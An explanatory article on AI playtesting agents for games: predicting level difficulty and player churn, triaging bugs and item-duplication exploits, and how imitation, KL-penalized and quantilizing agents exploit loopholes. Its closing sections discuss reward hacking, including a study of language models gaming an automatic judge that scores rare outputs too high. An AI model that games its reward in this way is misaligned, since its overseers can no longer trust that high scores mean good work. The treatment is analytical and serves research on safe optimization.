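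King now uses a playtesting agent when it designs levels. The agent has made tweaking levels significantly faster, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*. Sahar Asadi told Digital Trends that the agent gives designers measures of how hard a level is, and that King has built a second system on top of the agent to adjust levels. These are the company's own accounts, and faster work doesn't prove that the agent's forecasts are accurate.

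### When the board changes

The convolutional network had trouble adapting when the game changed. Fragkedaki, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Analysis of GAT and BERT for Human-Like Playtesting* that such networks often generalize poorly when the board size changes or designers add new mechanics, so developers have to adjust the model again. King's researchers presented this work at a conference in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025) and posted it publicly in July 2026.

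Part of the problem is that a grid doesn't show how the squares of a level are connected. Suppose candies that fall into a portal at the bottom left come out at the top right. The two squares are far apart on the grid, but what happens in one immediately affects the other. A convolutional network mostly combines information from squares that are close together, so it can easily miss this connection.

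Fragkedaki and colleagues tested two alternatives to convolutional networks. A graph attention network (GAT) treats the board as points joined by links, so a link can connect the two ends of a portal, and it learns how much weight to give each link. BERT is a network made for language, which the researchers adapted by describing the board as text. Both are meant to reduce the work of redesigning the model's input whenever the game changes. They performed better than convolutional networks on challenging board configurations, where a designer most needs a reliable forecast.

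### Same moves, different results

Fragkedaki and colleagues judge whether a model is human-like by how often it picks the move the player made and by how closely its performance across levels correlates with players' success rates. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In a level that takes 30 moves, a single move might decide whether the player wins, and 60% of players might get it right. An agent that made the same choices as players on the other 29 moves but always got the decisive one wrong would match them about 97% of the time, yet it would predict that nobody can pass the level. On another level, players might often choose between two equally good moves, with half taking the left one and half the right. An agent that always went left would match only half of their choices there but pass the level as often as they do.

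Always choosing the most likely move can also make an agent too consistent. In one example on Asadi's slides, the network gives the most human-like move a probability of 94%. If every move in a 30-move level were like this, and players chose each move independently, about 16% of attempts ($0.94^{30}$) would consist entirely of the most likely moves. The other 84% would include at least one less likely move, and some of those moves would be the mistakes that make people fail. An agent that samples moves from the network's probabilities would make such mistakes about as often as people do.

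### Agents that never saw a player

Researchers from Aalto University and the studio Rovio tried to predict difficulty without any recordings of moves. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (Roohi, Relas and colleagues, 2020) covers 168 levels of *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, a puzzle game in which players pop groups of bubbles with a limited number of moves. The researchers compared their predictions with data from 95,266 players.

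The RL agent trained separately on each level. It received rewards for winning, clearing goals and opening locks, a small penalty for each move, and a curiosity bonus. Training took an average of 60 hours per level, which is slow for a designer who wants to try out small changes.

The agents were not good substitutes for players. On later levels, they rarely won with the number of moves that players get. But an agent that is much worse than people can still predict how they will do, provided that the gap between them follows a pattern. Say the agent passes one level 5% of the time and players pass it 30% of the time, while on another level the figures are 10% and 40%. A straight line through these two points is:

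$$\text{player pass rate} = 20\% + 2 \times \text{agent pass rate}$$

If the agent passes a new level 8% of the time, the line predicts that players will pass it 36% of the time. Roohi and colleagues fitted this kind of model, a linear regression, using 16 measures of the agent's play instead of one, including how many of the level's goals the agent cleared and how many moves it had left when it won. These measures still carry information about a level that the agent almost never passes.

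The regression needs pass rates from levels that people have already played, but not their individual moves, so the "without players" in the paper's title applies only to the agents' training. To test the regression, the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the levels, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the pass rates of those left out. The predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points. They would therefore be useful for spotting a level that is far too hard, but not for telling whether its pass rate will be 50% or 55%.

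### Predicting who will quit

Difficulty alone doesn't explain quitting. In Roohi and colleagues' data, the correlation between a level's pass rate and its churn rate was only −0.14, but it strengthened to −0.59 when they counted only players who quit without completing the level. Fewer players also quit over hard levels later in the game, because those who gave up easily had already left.

An RL agent doesn't get frustrated, so the researchers added a simulation of 2,000 players, each with their own skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. They based each level's difficulty on the agent's play. A simulated player passes if a random number that depends on their skill is at least as high as the level's difficulty. After each failure, the player gets slightly better at the level.

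For example, a simulated player who starts a level of difficulty 0.60 with a skill of 0.50, and gains 0.03 after each failure, would pass on the fifth attempt. But if the player's persistence for that level is 3, the player quits after the fourth failure. A player who passes may still quit out of boredom. Those who quit don't reach the next level, so the remaining population gradually becomes more persistent.

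This simulation reduced the average error in predicted churn from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points but did not improve the predicted pass rates. When the researchers replaced the agent's difficulty estimates with players' real pass rates, the mean squared error for churn fell by another 71%. They conclude that their agents are not yet human-like enough. The result shows more directly that the difficulty estimates were too inaccurate. A studio might also correct them by using better measures of the agents' play, without making that play more human-like.

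The team fitted the simulation to the same 95,266 players, and had not yet tried it on levels under development. In the closest test to this, they left out the last fifth of the levels when fitting the model. It predicted churn on those levels better than the plain regression did, with a mean squared error of 0.00003 instead of 0.00016. But they warn that predictions can become less reliable as a studio adds levels, especially if the new levels play differently.

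New types of puzzle are a problem for both kinds of agent. An imitation agent has no demonstrations to copy. An RL agent can practice on the new puzzles straight away, but the old relationship between its results and players' results may no longer hold.

### An agent's best runs

A year later, in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the predictions for the hardest levels. They combined the RL agent with MCTS so that the agent could look ahead before choosing a move. On the five hardest levels, the old agent won at most 0.6% of its runs, while the new one won between 15 and 60%.

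They also changed which runs they used. For each level, they ranked the RL agent's 1,000 runs by how many moves it had left. They calculated the average number of moves left from the best 15% of runs and the share of goals cleared from the best 5%. For the agent's pass rate, they used all the runs because that gave the strongest correlation with players.

The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted pass rates, using the model with simulated players. Lower numbers are better.

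| Measures of the agent's play | RL agent | RL agent with MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 measures | 0.0195 | 0.0205 |
| 3 measures, averaged over all runs | 0.0198 | 0.0193 |
| 3 measures, 2 of them from the best runs | 0.0176 | 0.0142 |

With the original measures, the stronger agent predicted people no better than the weaker one. The best result corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the original method. These are root mean squared errors, which give more weight to large misses than the 11-point average above. The bottom-right figure combines all the MCTS agent's runs with the RL agent's best runs, so some of the improvement may come from having data on two agents.

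Roohi and colleagues took the idea of using the agent's best runs from *Estimating Player Completion Rate in Mobile Puzzle Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli, 2023), which had circulated before it was publicly posted. Kristensen and colleagues studied *Lily's Garden*, a puzzle game by Tactile Games, using data from about 900,000 players. They let the agent keep playing past the normal move limit and counted how many moves it needed. For each level, they took the longest run among the agent's best 5% and divided its move count by the move limit. This ratio predicted players' completion rates better than the same calculation with a larger share of the runs.

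The researchers offer a tentative explanation. Some runs are very long, and the longer a run lasts, the more its length depends on chance. Good runs vary less because many levels require a minimum number of moves. People also have a move limit, so their successful attempts are all fairly short.

Suppose two levels each have a limit of 30 moves. In its best runs, an agent needs 24 moves on level A and 33 on level B. But it sometimes gets badly lost on level A, so it averages 60 moves there and 50 on level B. The averages suggest that A is harder. If people don't get lost the way the agent does, they will probably find B harder, as the best runs suggest.

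Kristensen and colleagues also found that better play could make predictions worse. They trained one agent on the first hundred levels and tested it on others without further training. A second agent, trained the same way, also practiced on each test level. The second agent was the best player of all the agents tested, but its results correlated less with players' completion rates than those of an agent that clicked at random. The first agent was the weakest of the trained agents and had the strongest correlation. The researchers think the second agent had memorized some levels while still learning others, so its results depended on how far its training had progressed.

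These correlations compare rankings, so they show whether levels that are harder for the agent are also harder for players, but not how many players will pass. The test also used only 20 new levels and nine earlier ones, so a few unusual levels could have changed the order of the agents.

In a smaller experiment, *Automated Playtesting of Matching Tile Games* (2019) compared agents with 41 people on three fixed boards. MCTS scored higher than the average person, but the people and all the agents got their highest scores on the same board. A random ranking would put that board first a third of the time, so this agreement only weakly supports the other results.

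The findings from *Angry Birds Dream Blast* and *Lily's Garden* show that an agent can be useful for ranking puzzle levels by difficulty without playing like a person, but they don't show that it predicts players as well as an imitation agent would. Roohi and colleagues did not run an imitation agent on their levels, and they call a comparison of existing approaches on the same game an important next step. That comparison would also have to account for the effort of collecting recordings of individual moves, which may never have been stored, even for an older game.

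### Using players' records as well

The same level can be hard for one group of players and easy for another. After roughly the first hundred levels of *Lily's Garden*, players typically needed about three attempts to complete a level, but some needed more than 30 on a hard one. The average number of attempts also depends on who has reached the level so far. If the first people to reach level 500 are mostly experts, the level will look easier than later players will find it.

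Kristensen and Burelli therefore combined data from RL agents, which described each of the game's first 500 levels, with records of groups of players, which described the people who would play them. In every situation they tested, models that used both were the most accurate. The agents did not have to imitate anyone, because the records provided the information about human behavior.

A pass rate also leaves out a lot of what happens during an attempt. Two levels can have the same pass rate even though most failures on one are near misses and most on the other are hopeless. Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli (2021), in *Statistical Modelling of Level Difficulty in Puzzle Games*, modeled how many moves players need to complete a level, including those who would have finished after the move limit. If $f(m)$ is the estimated share of attempts that would succeed after exactly $m$ moves, then the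 completion rate with a limit of $M$ moves is:

$$c(M) = \sum_{m=0}^{M} f(m)$$

For example, if 40% of attempts succeed within 30 moves and another 8% would succeed in 31 to 35 moves, raising the limit to 35 should raise the completion rate to 48%. In data from 4,000 levels, the fitted curve stayed within 5 percentage points of players' cumulative results up to the move limit on 99% of levels. But the curve beyond the limit is an extrapolation, and on about 15% of levels the fitting procedure failed to produce a reliable curve.

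The same curve could be a stricter test of a playtesting agent than pass rate alone. An agent with the right pass rate might still finish much earlier or later than people do. Comparing its whole curve with theirs would reveal this, even if no single move matched.

### Language models as players

A language model can also take on a persona from a prompt, as Maniar and Banatt's agent does. In two completed runs with different personas, the agent took different routes through their role-playing game and did different side quests. The researchers suggest this could help developers notice when a game offers too little to one kind of player.

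This shows that the prompt changes the agent's behavior, but not that people who avoid combat would take the same route. The agent also plays through commands such as "talk to this character", so it doesn't have to aim or time a jump. In the main test runs, the researchers skipped the fights to save time, so those runs can't show whether the fights are too hard.

Other researchers have begun to compare language models' reviews of games with those of real players. *MeepleLM* (2026) presents a model that reads a board game's rulebook and writes a review as a given persona. The researchers generated 100 reviews for each of 207 games to see whether the ratings were distributed like those of real players. Reviews of well-known games may already be in a language model's training data, so the 34 games released in 2024 and 2025 provide a better test of prediction. But the model never plays the games,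 so it can't detect when a rule that looks simple on paper is hard to follow in play.

In *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), three language models play computer games with a mouse and keyboard, then fill in a 24-item questionnaire on topics such as the controls and the quality of the game's introduction. Ten people filled in the same questionnaire after a total of 100 playthroughs, so the models' opinions can be compared directly with theirs. However, ten people can't represent the range of customers that a commercial game attracts.

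Neither project predicts how many players will fail a level or quit. Quitting may be especially hard to predict with agents like Maniar and Banatt's, because their program prompts the agent to continue whenever it stops before reaching its goal, while a stuck player can close the game. To forecast how many players will quit, a studio would still need something like the persistence and boredom in Roohi and colleagues' simulation, fitted to records of when real players gave up.

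## Which bugs cost a studio money

A long test run can easily find more bugs than a studio has time to fix, so the studio has to decide which to fix and which to ship. A bad decision can be very expensive. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *Cyberpunk 2077*, which was removed from the PlayStation Store for poor quality after seven years of development. Smaller studios lose money too. Cliff Harris of Positech Games, interviewed in *How developers really deal with bugs*, says players can now get refunds, so a developer has "only temporarily got their money".

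Most complaints probably cost much less. *What issues make or break your game?*, a Stanford student paper by Liu, sorted over 100,000 reviews on the game store Steam into ten categories, such as bugs, balance and controls. Most categories had a negligible effect on review scores and estimated revenue. This is weak evidence about any single bug, because one category can include both a typo and a crash that destroys a week's progress.

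### How studios rank bugs

Software teams call the ranking of bugs triage. Coding Horror's *Not All Bugs Are Worth Fixing* describes a meeting in which the team goes through the testers' list and asks, among other things, how bad each bug is, how often it happens and what it would cost to fix.

Bugs at the extremes of severity and frequency are easy to rank. A crash that hits half of all players comes first, and a slightly crooked picture in a room that nobody enters comes last. For bugs in the middle, a developer writing in Microsoft's *Bug Triage* says there is no objective algorithm, so often a couple of people discuss the bug and decide. He adds that some kinds of bug get fixed sooner because they have strong advocates, such as teams that track a metric. A testing agent that produces neat statistics about one kind of bug could distort the ranking in the same way.

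A studio also needs to reproduce the bug. Harris says almost everything depends on this, because once he can see a crash happen, he can usually fix it. Rob Dodd of the studio Fireproof had to fix a bug that very rarely made guns fall through the floor when an enemy dropped them. Players sometimes had to pick up a particular gun, so the bug could block progress. Dodd wrote a program that dropped a gun every second with a random speed, spin and height, and left it running overnight. A couple of the few thousand guns fell through. The program had recorded how each drop started, so he could repeat the fall as often as he liked, and he fixed the bug with one line of code.

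Dodd's program worked because it made thousands of attempts and kept exact records. It didn't play like a person or try to win, but agents that do either can use the same method. A studio that can't reproduce a bug may have to repair its effects by hand. In Amazon Games' online role-playing game *New World*, a rare bug left characters stuck between the main world and a battle mode. The company says in a post reprinted in Icy Veins' *Developer Blog on Most Current New World Issues* that it could not reproduce the bug internally and that freeing each character took a lot of manual work.

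A repair can fail or break something else, which adds to its expected cost. In *We'll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) found the same repair listed in the August and September 2019 update notes for the shooter *Warframe*, which suggests that the first attempt didn't work. One developer told them that games are so interconnected that developers can easily bring back a crash they have fixed.

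### One player finds it, others copy it

Test play can show roughly how many players will run into a bug by accident. This number is misleading for exploits, because players who hear about an exploit may use it deliberately.

In an invented example, a game has 1 million players. In one spot, a character can get stuck between two rocks, and 2% of players, or 20,000 people, will run into this. The game also has a trick for duplicating items. Only 1 player in 100,000, or 10 people, would discover it unaided, but some of them post videos, and 5% of all players, or 50,000 people, copy it.

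Suppose the studio runs 500 tests with a perfect human-like agent, and each test reproduces one randomly chosen player. The agent will get stuck between the rocks in about 10 of these tests. The chance that it will discover the duplication trick in any of them is about 0.5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing each bug at least once, the studio would need about 150 tests for the rocks and about 300,000 for the trick. At one hour per test, 300,000 tests would take 34 years of play.

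After release, the trick has a million chances to come to light. If $N$ is the number of players, $p$ is the chance that any one of them discovers the trick unaided, and $r$ is the share who will use it once it is public, then the expected number of users is approximately:

$$N\,r\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one player discovers the trick, which is more than 99.99% with the numbers above. If the trick were ten times harder to discover, the chance would still be 63%, and the expected number of users would fall only from about 50,000 to about 32,000. If the rocks were ten times harder to get stuck between, the number of stuck players would fall from 20,000 to 2,000. So for an exploit, whether anyone will find it matters more to the studio than how many players will.

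The formula assumes that every discovery becomes public. Players who profit from a trick have a reason to keep it secret, which limits copying but also keeps the studio from finding out.

The human-like agent is the better choice for the rocks because it both finds them and estimates how many customers will get stuck. A reward-maximizing agent could also find them, as Bergdahl and colleagues' agents found the traps in their test level, but it couldn't provide that estimate. A reward-maximizing agent is the better choice for the duplication trick if its reward depends on how much it owns.

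The assumption that 5% of players will copy the trick is the hardest to check. In *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, Kim and Tsvetkova (2020) studied more than a million matches of an online shooter and found that cheating was likely to spread only to players who had both seen others cheat and suffered from it. So a video alone may not lead many players to copy the trick, but a trick that takes a minute to learn may spread more easily than the cheating they studied.

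### What studios repair after release

Update notes, the lists of changes that studios publish with each new version of a game, offer some evidence of what studios consider worth fixing. In *Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform*, Lin, Bezemer and Hassan (2017) counted an update as urgent if it came out on the same day as the previous one, arrived faster than the game's normal schedule, or if its developers called it a hotfix. Truelove and colleagues sorted the fixes in all kinds of updates into 20 types, then checked which types appeared most often in urgent ones.

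| | Lin and colleagues | Truelove and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The 50 most popular on Steam in January 2016 | 30 of the most popular on Steam in June 2020 |
| Material | Notes for 357 urgent updates | 12,122 repairs in 723 updates |
| Leading categories | Features that don't work (64% of urgent updates), then crashes and visual bugs | Wrong or missing information, graphics, and actions that players wrongly can or can't perform |
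| Exploits and loopholes | Loopholes in the rules appear in 23% of urgent updates | Among the three least common types, and the least likely to be in an urgent update |

Many commonly fixed bugs are ones that neither kind of agent is built to detect. For example, an agent can finish a quest while the screen shows the wrong reward, and its score won't change. Truelove and colleagues suggest that automated tests might do well on information and graphics bugs, because these mostly don't depend on complicated interaction. Such tests would need a good oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the game's output is correct, more than an agent that plays well.

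Crashes made up only 580 of the 12,122 repairs, but 38% of crash repairs were in urgent updates, the highest share for any bug type. Crashes also came back most often after an attempted repair.

Truelove and colleagues also surveyed 47 game developers and asked whether each type of bug was likely to damage the game experience severely. Exploits received the third-highest number of "strongly agree" answers, after crashes and action bugs, yet they were the least likely to be fixed in an urgent update. The researchers say the reason is unclear, but suggest that developers may overestimate the damage exploits do.

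Another explanation is that update notes omit many of the repairs. A studio can close an exploit on its own servers without sending players a new version, and it has good reason not to describe a trick that still works for some players. The data also came from a search for lines with words such as "fix" and "corrected". If a studio closed an exploit by lowering a price and listed this as a balance change, the search could miss it.

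The difference between 23% in one study and last place in the other also comes partly from definitions. Lin and colleagues counted urgent updates that mention a loophole, while Truelove and colleagues calculated what share of all exploit repairs came in urgent updates. Lin and colleagues also count ordinary flaws in a game's rules as loopholes, such as one in the fighting game *Brawlhalla* that gave players unintended protection when they dodged away from a thrown weapon. Truelove and colleagues might well have classified that flaw differently.

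Both studies cover popular games that were still receiving updates. They show which bugs the studios chose to fix after release, but not how much money each bug cost or how many bugs testers had already removed.

### Duplicated coins and grenades

Players of *New World* trade with each other for coins, so duplicated coins affect everyone's prices. Amazon turned off all coin transfers between players on November 1, 2021, because players had found a way to duplicate coins and items while trading, according to Dexerto's *New World ban waves hit* (2021). The shutdown created another bug, which let players duplicate coins by upgrading their territories. Amazon fixed it in the update that turned trading back on. Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns wealth and character transfers back on* reported the return of trading the week after the shutdown.

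Players later found that they could duplicate furniture, including rare trophies that make a character stronger, and Amazon shut the economy down again, as PC Gamer's *Amazon Games switches off New World's entire economy* reports. Amazon restored trading within days. According to its statement, quoted in MMO Fallout's *New World Permabans 1660 Cheaters* (2021), it permanently banned more than 1,200 players and then another 460. A first round of bans removed over 80% of the value of the duplicated coins and items. By November 15, Amazon had removed 98% of what remained, as GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* reports. The rest belonged to players who had stumbled on the bug without exploiting it.

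Blizzard's role-playing game *Diablo IV* had a similar problem in August 2023. According to Dot Esports' *Diablo 4 trading suspended as devs investigate duplication exploit*, a player offered gold or items to another player, forced the game to close, and logged back in. Both players then had the goods. GamesRadar's *Diablo 4 player trading re-enabled as Blizzard stamps out gold duplication exploit* reports that Blizzard suspended all trading and restored it about a day later, after what the company called a "backend fix". Blizzard later suspended trading again because of another duplication bug.

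In February 2026, players of the online shooter *ARC Raiders* discovered how to duplicate grenades and other equipment. PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders dishes out a hotfix, 'squashing the item duplication bug'* (2026) reports that players who held several copies of an item could use it endlessly after moving part of the stack to a second quick-use slot. A popular streamer, TheBurntPeanut, threw heaps of grenades down an elevator shaft during a broadcast. HotHardware's *Arc Raiders Finally Starts Cracking Down On Duplication Exploit Cheaters* (2026) reports that his videos about the trick had more than 130,000 views.

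The developer, Embark Studios, released a fix within hours of that day's regular update, but dealing with the consequences took longer. A week later, in *An Update on Recent Exploits and Corrective Actions* (2026), the company blamed "a design flaw on our part". It had spent the week checking players' reports against its data, separating accidents from deliberate abuse, and measuring the effect on the game's economy. It announced warnings for minor cases, suspensions for severe ones, and the removal of coins gained from the exploits.

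Reversing the damage can take months if the studio notices late or has to build new software to do it. At the end of 2024, Goodgame Studios identified an exploit that thousands of players had used to duplicate billions of defensive tools. It announced the final correction in March 2025 and reset the exploiters' stocks to what they had owned before (*Tool Duplication Exploit*, 2025). In August 2026, Supercell also rolled back individual accounts after *Boom Beach* players obtained too many keycards, and it required everyone to install a new version of the game (*Keycards Exploit*, 2026).

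A less precise correction also harms honest players. After a duplication exploit in the online game *Corepunk*, the developer rolled its servers back to their state before the faulty update, according to MMOHuts' *Corepunk rolls back servers after duping exploit tied to patch 0.96*. Players who had never used the exploit also lost the progress they had made since the update.

Leaving the duplicated money in the game also does harm. Eleventh Hour Games, which makes *Last Epoch*, turned off trading between players after a gold exploit and said that prices were stabilizing. Some players disagreed on the studio's forum, writing that the exploit had been in use all weekend, that good items still cost three to five times as much as before, and that they were giving up on trading or on the game. Others pointed out that honest sellers had also become rich by selling to exploiters at inflated prices.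 These complaints come from a few angry customers, but they show why an exploit is difficult to undo after the money has changed hands.

In their statements, the studios do not say how much money any of these incidents cost. The statements do show that the incidents took up staff time and temporarily removed a feature that customers use. If a game sells items for real money, duplicated items may also reduce sales.

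### Which agents could have found these exploits

The *ARC Raiders* trick used ordinary inventory controls. A reward-maximizing agent could have found it if it had those controls and was rewarded for the number of items it had or used. A human-like agent would probably have needed a recording of someone splitting stacks in just that way.

The *Diablo IV* exploit required one player to close the program in the middle of a trade, so neither kind of agent would have found it with the usual actions of moving, fighting and trading. An agent would need a second player to trade with, plus actions for quitting the game and logging in again. Developers who thought to include these might find the bug without an agent.

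Amazon says that people found the coin exploit in *New World* through "packet manipulation", according to PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits*. This means altering the messages between a player's computer and the game's server. An agent that only presses buttons can't do this, however long it trains. Security tests can look for such exploits by sending the server faulty or unexpected messages.

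Some exploits also require many players. *New World* players learned to win territorial battles by repeatedly casting certain spells while capturing a control point, which slowed the game down for everyone. A single agent casting the same spells in an empty test level would probably cause no noticeable slowdown.

A good test oracle could help catch many duplication bugs, whoever is playing. If one player has 100 coins and another has 50, they should still have 150 between them after a trade, or slightly less if the game charges a fee. A program can check this after every trade and flag any increase. It would need only one occurrence to detect the bug, whereas a tester watching recordings might need to see several to understand it. The same check can run after release. Amazon already tracked how much gold entered and left the *New World* economy each day, although a daily total would be slow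 to reveal a small discrepancy.

### Bugs that studios leave alone

Some bugs are not worth fixing, and a few make a game more enjoyable. Charles Randall, a programmer on *Assassin's Creed 2*, spent more than a year trying to find out why animations sometimes went missing in fights. He never found the cause, so he made the game detect the problem and play a different animation. The result probably looks slightly wrong now and then, but nobody complained.

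*Hyper Light Drifter* attracts speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible and often use glitches to skip parts of them. Two days after release, one found a way through the walls by deliberately getting trapped in crystal, which pushed the character inside a wall. The developers had never tried this. They moved some crystals away from important walls, but a complete fix might have required a major overhaul. Designer Teddy Dief had also begun to wonder whether breaking through the walls might be "kinda cool". The developers decided to let players through but kill their characters after a few seconds. This left speedrunners room for some tricks and gave ordinary players who got there by accident time to realize they were in the wrong place.

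This was acceptable in *Hyper Light Drifter* because a player who skips a wall doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage. In a competitive online game, the same hole could let one player shoot others from inside the wall, so a bug's ranking also depends on the game it is in.

Bugs that no human hand could exploit, such as getting through a wall by alternating two buttons 60 times a second, can still cost a studio money because players can use software. One person can write a script, or macro, that sends a precise sequence of button presses faster than any thumb could, and share it with thousands of others. The *New World* coin exploit was beyond human hands from the start, and it still shut down the economy. Amazon also had to remove the gold from the game's fishing chests, for honest players too, because of bots, programs that play the game automatically. The bots kept fishing after a person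 would have become bored, which didn't require a bug.

A studio can refuse impossible inputs instead of repairing every bug that depends on them. *New World*'s server checks each player's inputs against certain limits before accepting them. If the server ignored more than 15 button presses a second, for example, the trick with 60 presses would stop working. But a speed limit wouldn't stop a script that plays at a human pace with perfect timing, or one that repeats a slow but profitable trade all night.

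A studio that runs an online game with an economy has good reason to use some reward-maximizing agents without human limits, and to take their findings seriously even if no tester can repeat them by hand. In a single-player game, a trick that requires a script mostly affects the person who chose to run it, so the studio can usually leave it unfixed.

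## How imitation and optimization each treat a loophole

Whether an agent uses a loophole depends on how often people use it, how many points it earns, and how strongly training pushes the agent toward a higher score. In the invented level with the faulty wall, taking the corridor earns 1 point, taking the shortcut through the wall earns 2, and players take the shortcut in 1 session out of 1,000.

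### Rare behavior in a limited sample

An agent that imitated players perfectly would go through the wall in 1 run out of 1,000. Its chance of doing so at least once in $n$ runs is:

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

For 3,000 runs, this is about 95%. A studio that runs the level that many times overnight would probably record the bug, but in only about three runs.

A real imitator learns from a limited number of recordings. With 500 demonstrations, there is a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) that none of them shows a player using the wall, so the agent has no example to copy. There is a 30% chance that exactly one does, in which case an agent that matched its data would use the wall in 1 run out of 500, twice as often as players do. An agent that matches any set of 500 recordings will use the wall either never or more often than players do, because the true rate is lower than 1 in 500.

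Which players the studio records can matter much more than how many. If it recorded speedrunners who use the wall in nine sessions out of ten, an agent cloned from them would use it just as often. The agent would look like a reward-maximizing one even though its training never used the score.

These frequencies make no difference to a full optimizer that has discovered the wall. If it goes through the wall with probability $p$, its expected score is $1 + p$, so it maximizes its score by going through every time ($p = 1$).

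### A penalty for departing from human play

Developers can also train an agent to raise its score without moving far from how people play. They start with a policy that imitates players, called the base policy and written $\pi_0$, and subtract a penalty when the agent departs from it. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

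Here $y$ is one way of playing the level, either through the corridor or through the wall. The logarithm compares how likely the agent and the base policy are to play that way, and the sum averages this over the agent's play. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the agent always goes through the wall, the divergence is $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, because the agent is 1,000 times more likely than the base policy to go that way.

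The training objective is then the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where the developers choose the number $\beta$. If the base policy imitates players perfectly, the objective in the invented level is:

$$1 + p - \beta\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{0.001} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.999}\right]$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero, which gives:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\; e^{1/\beta}$$

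The left side is the agent's odds of using the wall, and the fraction on the right is the players' odds. Training multiplies the players' odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the multiplier is about 148.

| Agent | Share of runs that use the wall | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.3% | about 1,100 |
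| $\beta = 0.2$ | 13% | 22 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 96% | 1 |
| Full optimizer that has found the wall | 100% | 1 |

The change is abrupt. The agent still takes the corridor most of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ but hardly ever at $\beta = 0.1$.

The same calculation works for any number of options. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) carries it out with a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. For each option, the derivative is zero when $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every option. Taking exponentials gives the best policy:

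$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The result predates its use in training language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory work from the 2000s and notes that the same distribution appears in statistical physics. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops a Bayesian interpretation, in which the base policy is a prior belief about what to do and the reward is evidence that updates it.

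### How the two causes add up

Taking logarithms of the odds separates the two possible sources of loophole-seeking. If $p_0$ is the base policy's probability of using the wall and $G$ is the extra reward for doing so, then:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{G}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the behavior the agent imitates, and the second comes from optimization. Either term can make the loophole common. At $\beta = 0.2$, the agent uses the wall in 13% of runs if players use it in 0.1% of sessions, and in 94% of runs if players use it in 10% of sessions.

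The second term also depends on how many points the loophole is worth. If the wall were worth 11 points instead of 2, the gain would be 10, and even an agent with $\beta = 1$ would use the wall in 96% of runs. A bug that duplicates items could be worth thousands of points, so a value of $\beta$ that works well in ordinary play may barely restrain an agent that finds such a bug.

However, no reward can introduce behavior that the base policy gives zero probability, because zero times any number is zero. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a version of the formula for sequences of decisions, which replaces the immediate reward with the reward expected over the rest of the sequence. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary optimization over the actions that the base policy might take. An agent optimized this way would always use the wall, even if only one player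 in a million did.

Designers can miss a loophole in the testing reward just as they can miss a hole in the wall. If the reward is wrong in 1 session out of 1,000 and they check it by watching 500 ordinary sessions, there is again a 61% chance that they never see the mistake. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies this problem in language models, where an automatic judge can be accurate on typical outputs but score a few rare ones far too high. Correcting the judge with expert ratings of ordinary samples did not stop the reward hacking. Using expert ratings of examples from a different distribution, designed to make the corrected judge safe to optimize, helped. The lesson for a studio is to check a testing reward on unusual play before training an agent on it.

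### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, another compromise between copying and maximizing. It ranks everything the base policy might do by reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and chooses at random from that fraction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

With $q = 0.1$, the best tenth of the sessions in the invented level includes the 0.1% of all sessions in which players go through the wall and another 9.9% in which they use the corridor. The agent chooses at random from this tenth, so it goes through the wall 1% of the time, ten times as often as players do.

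This limit holds for any behavior. A quantilizer only discards some of the base policy's behavior and scales up the rest, so it makes nothing more than $1/q$ times as likely. Let $c(y)$ be the cost of behavior $y$, which can be any harm that is never negative, including one that the designers forgot to put in the reward. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's policy, then:

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y)$$

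The expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of the base policy when $q = 0.1$, even if the designers don't know what the cost is. This quantilizer uses the wall in 1% of runs whether it is worth 2 points or 2,000, whereas an agent with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ would use a 2,000-point wall practically every time.

*renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that the two methods are closely related, since both result from penalties in the Rényi family of divergences. The KL divergence averages over everything the agent does, so a large change in a rare behavior may add little to the penalty. The penalty that produces a quantilizer depends only on the behavior whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

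The same protection slows a studio's search for exploits. At $q = 0.1$, the studio would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the agent use the wall. At $q = 0.001$, the agent would use the wall every time, but the studio can't tell in advance which value of $q$ will isolate an exploit unless it knows how rare that exploit is.

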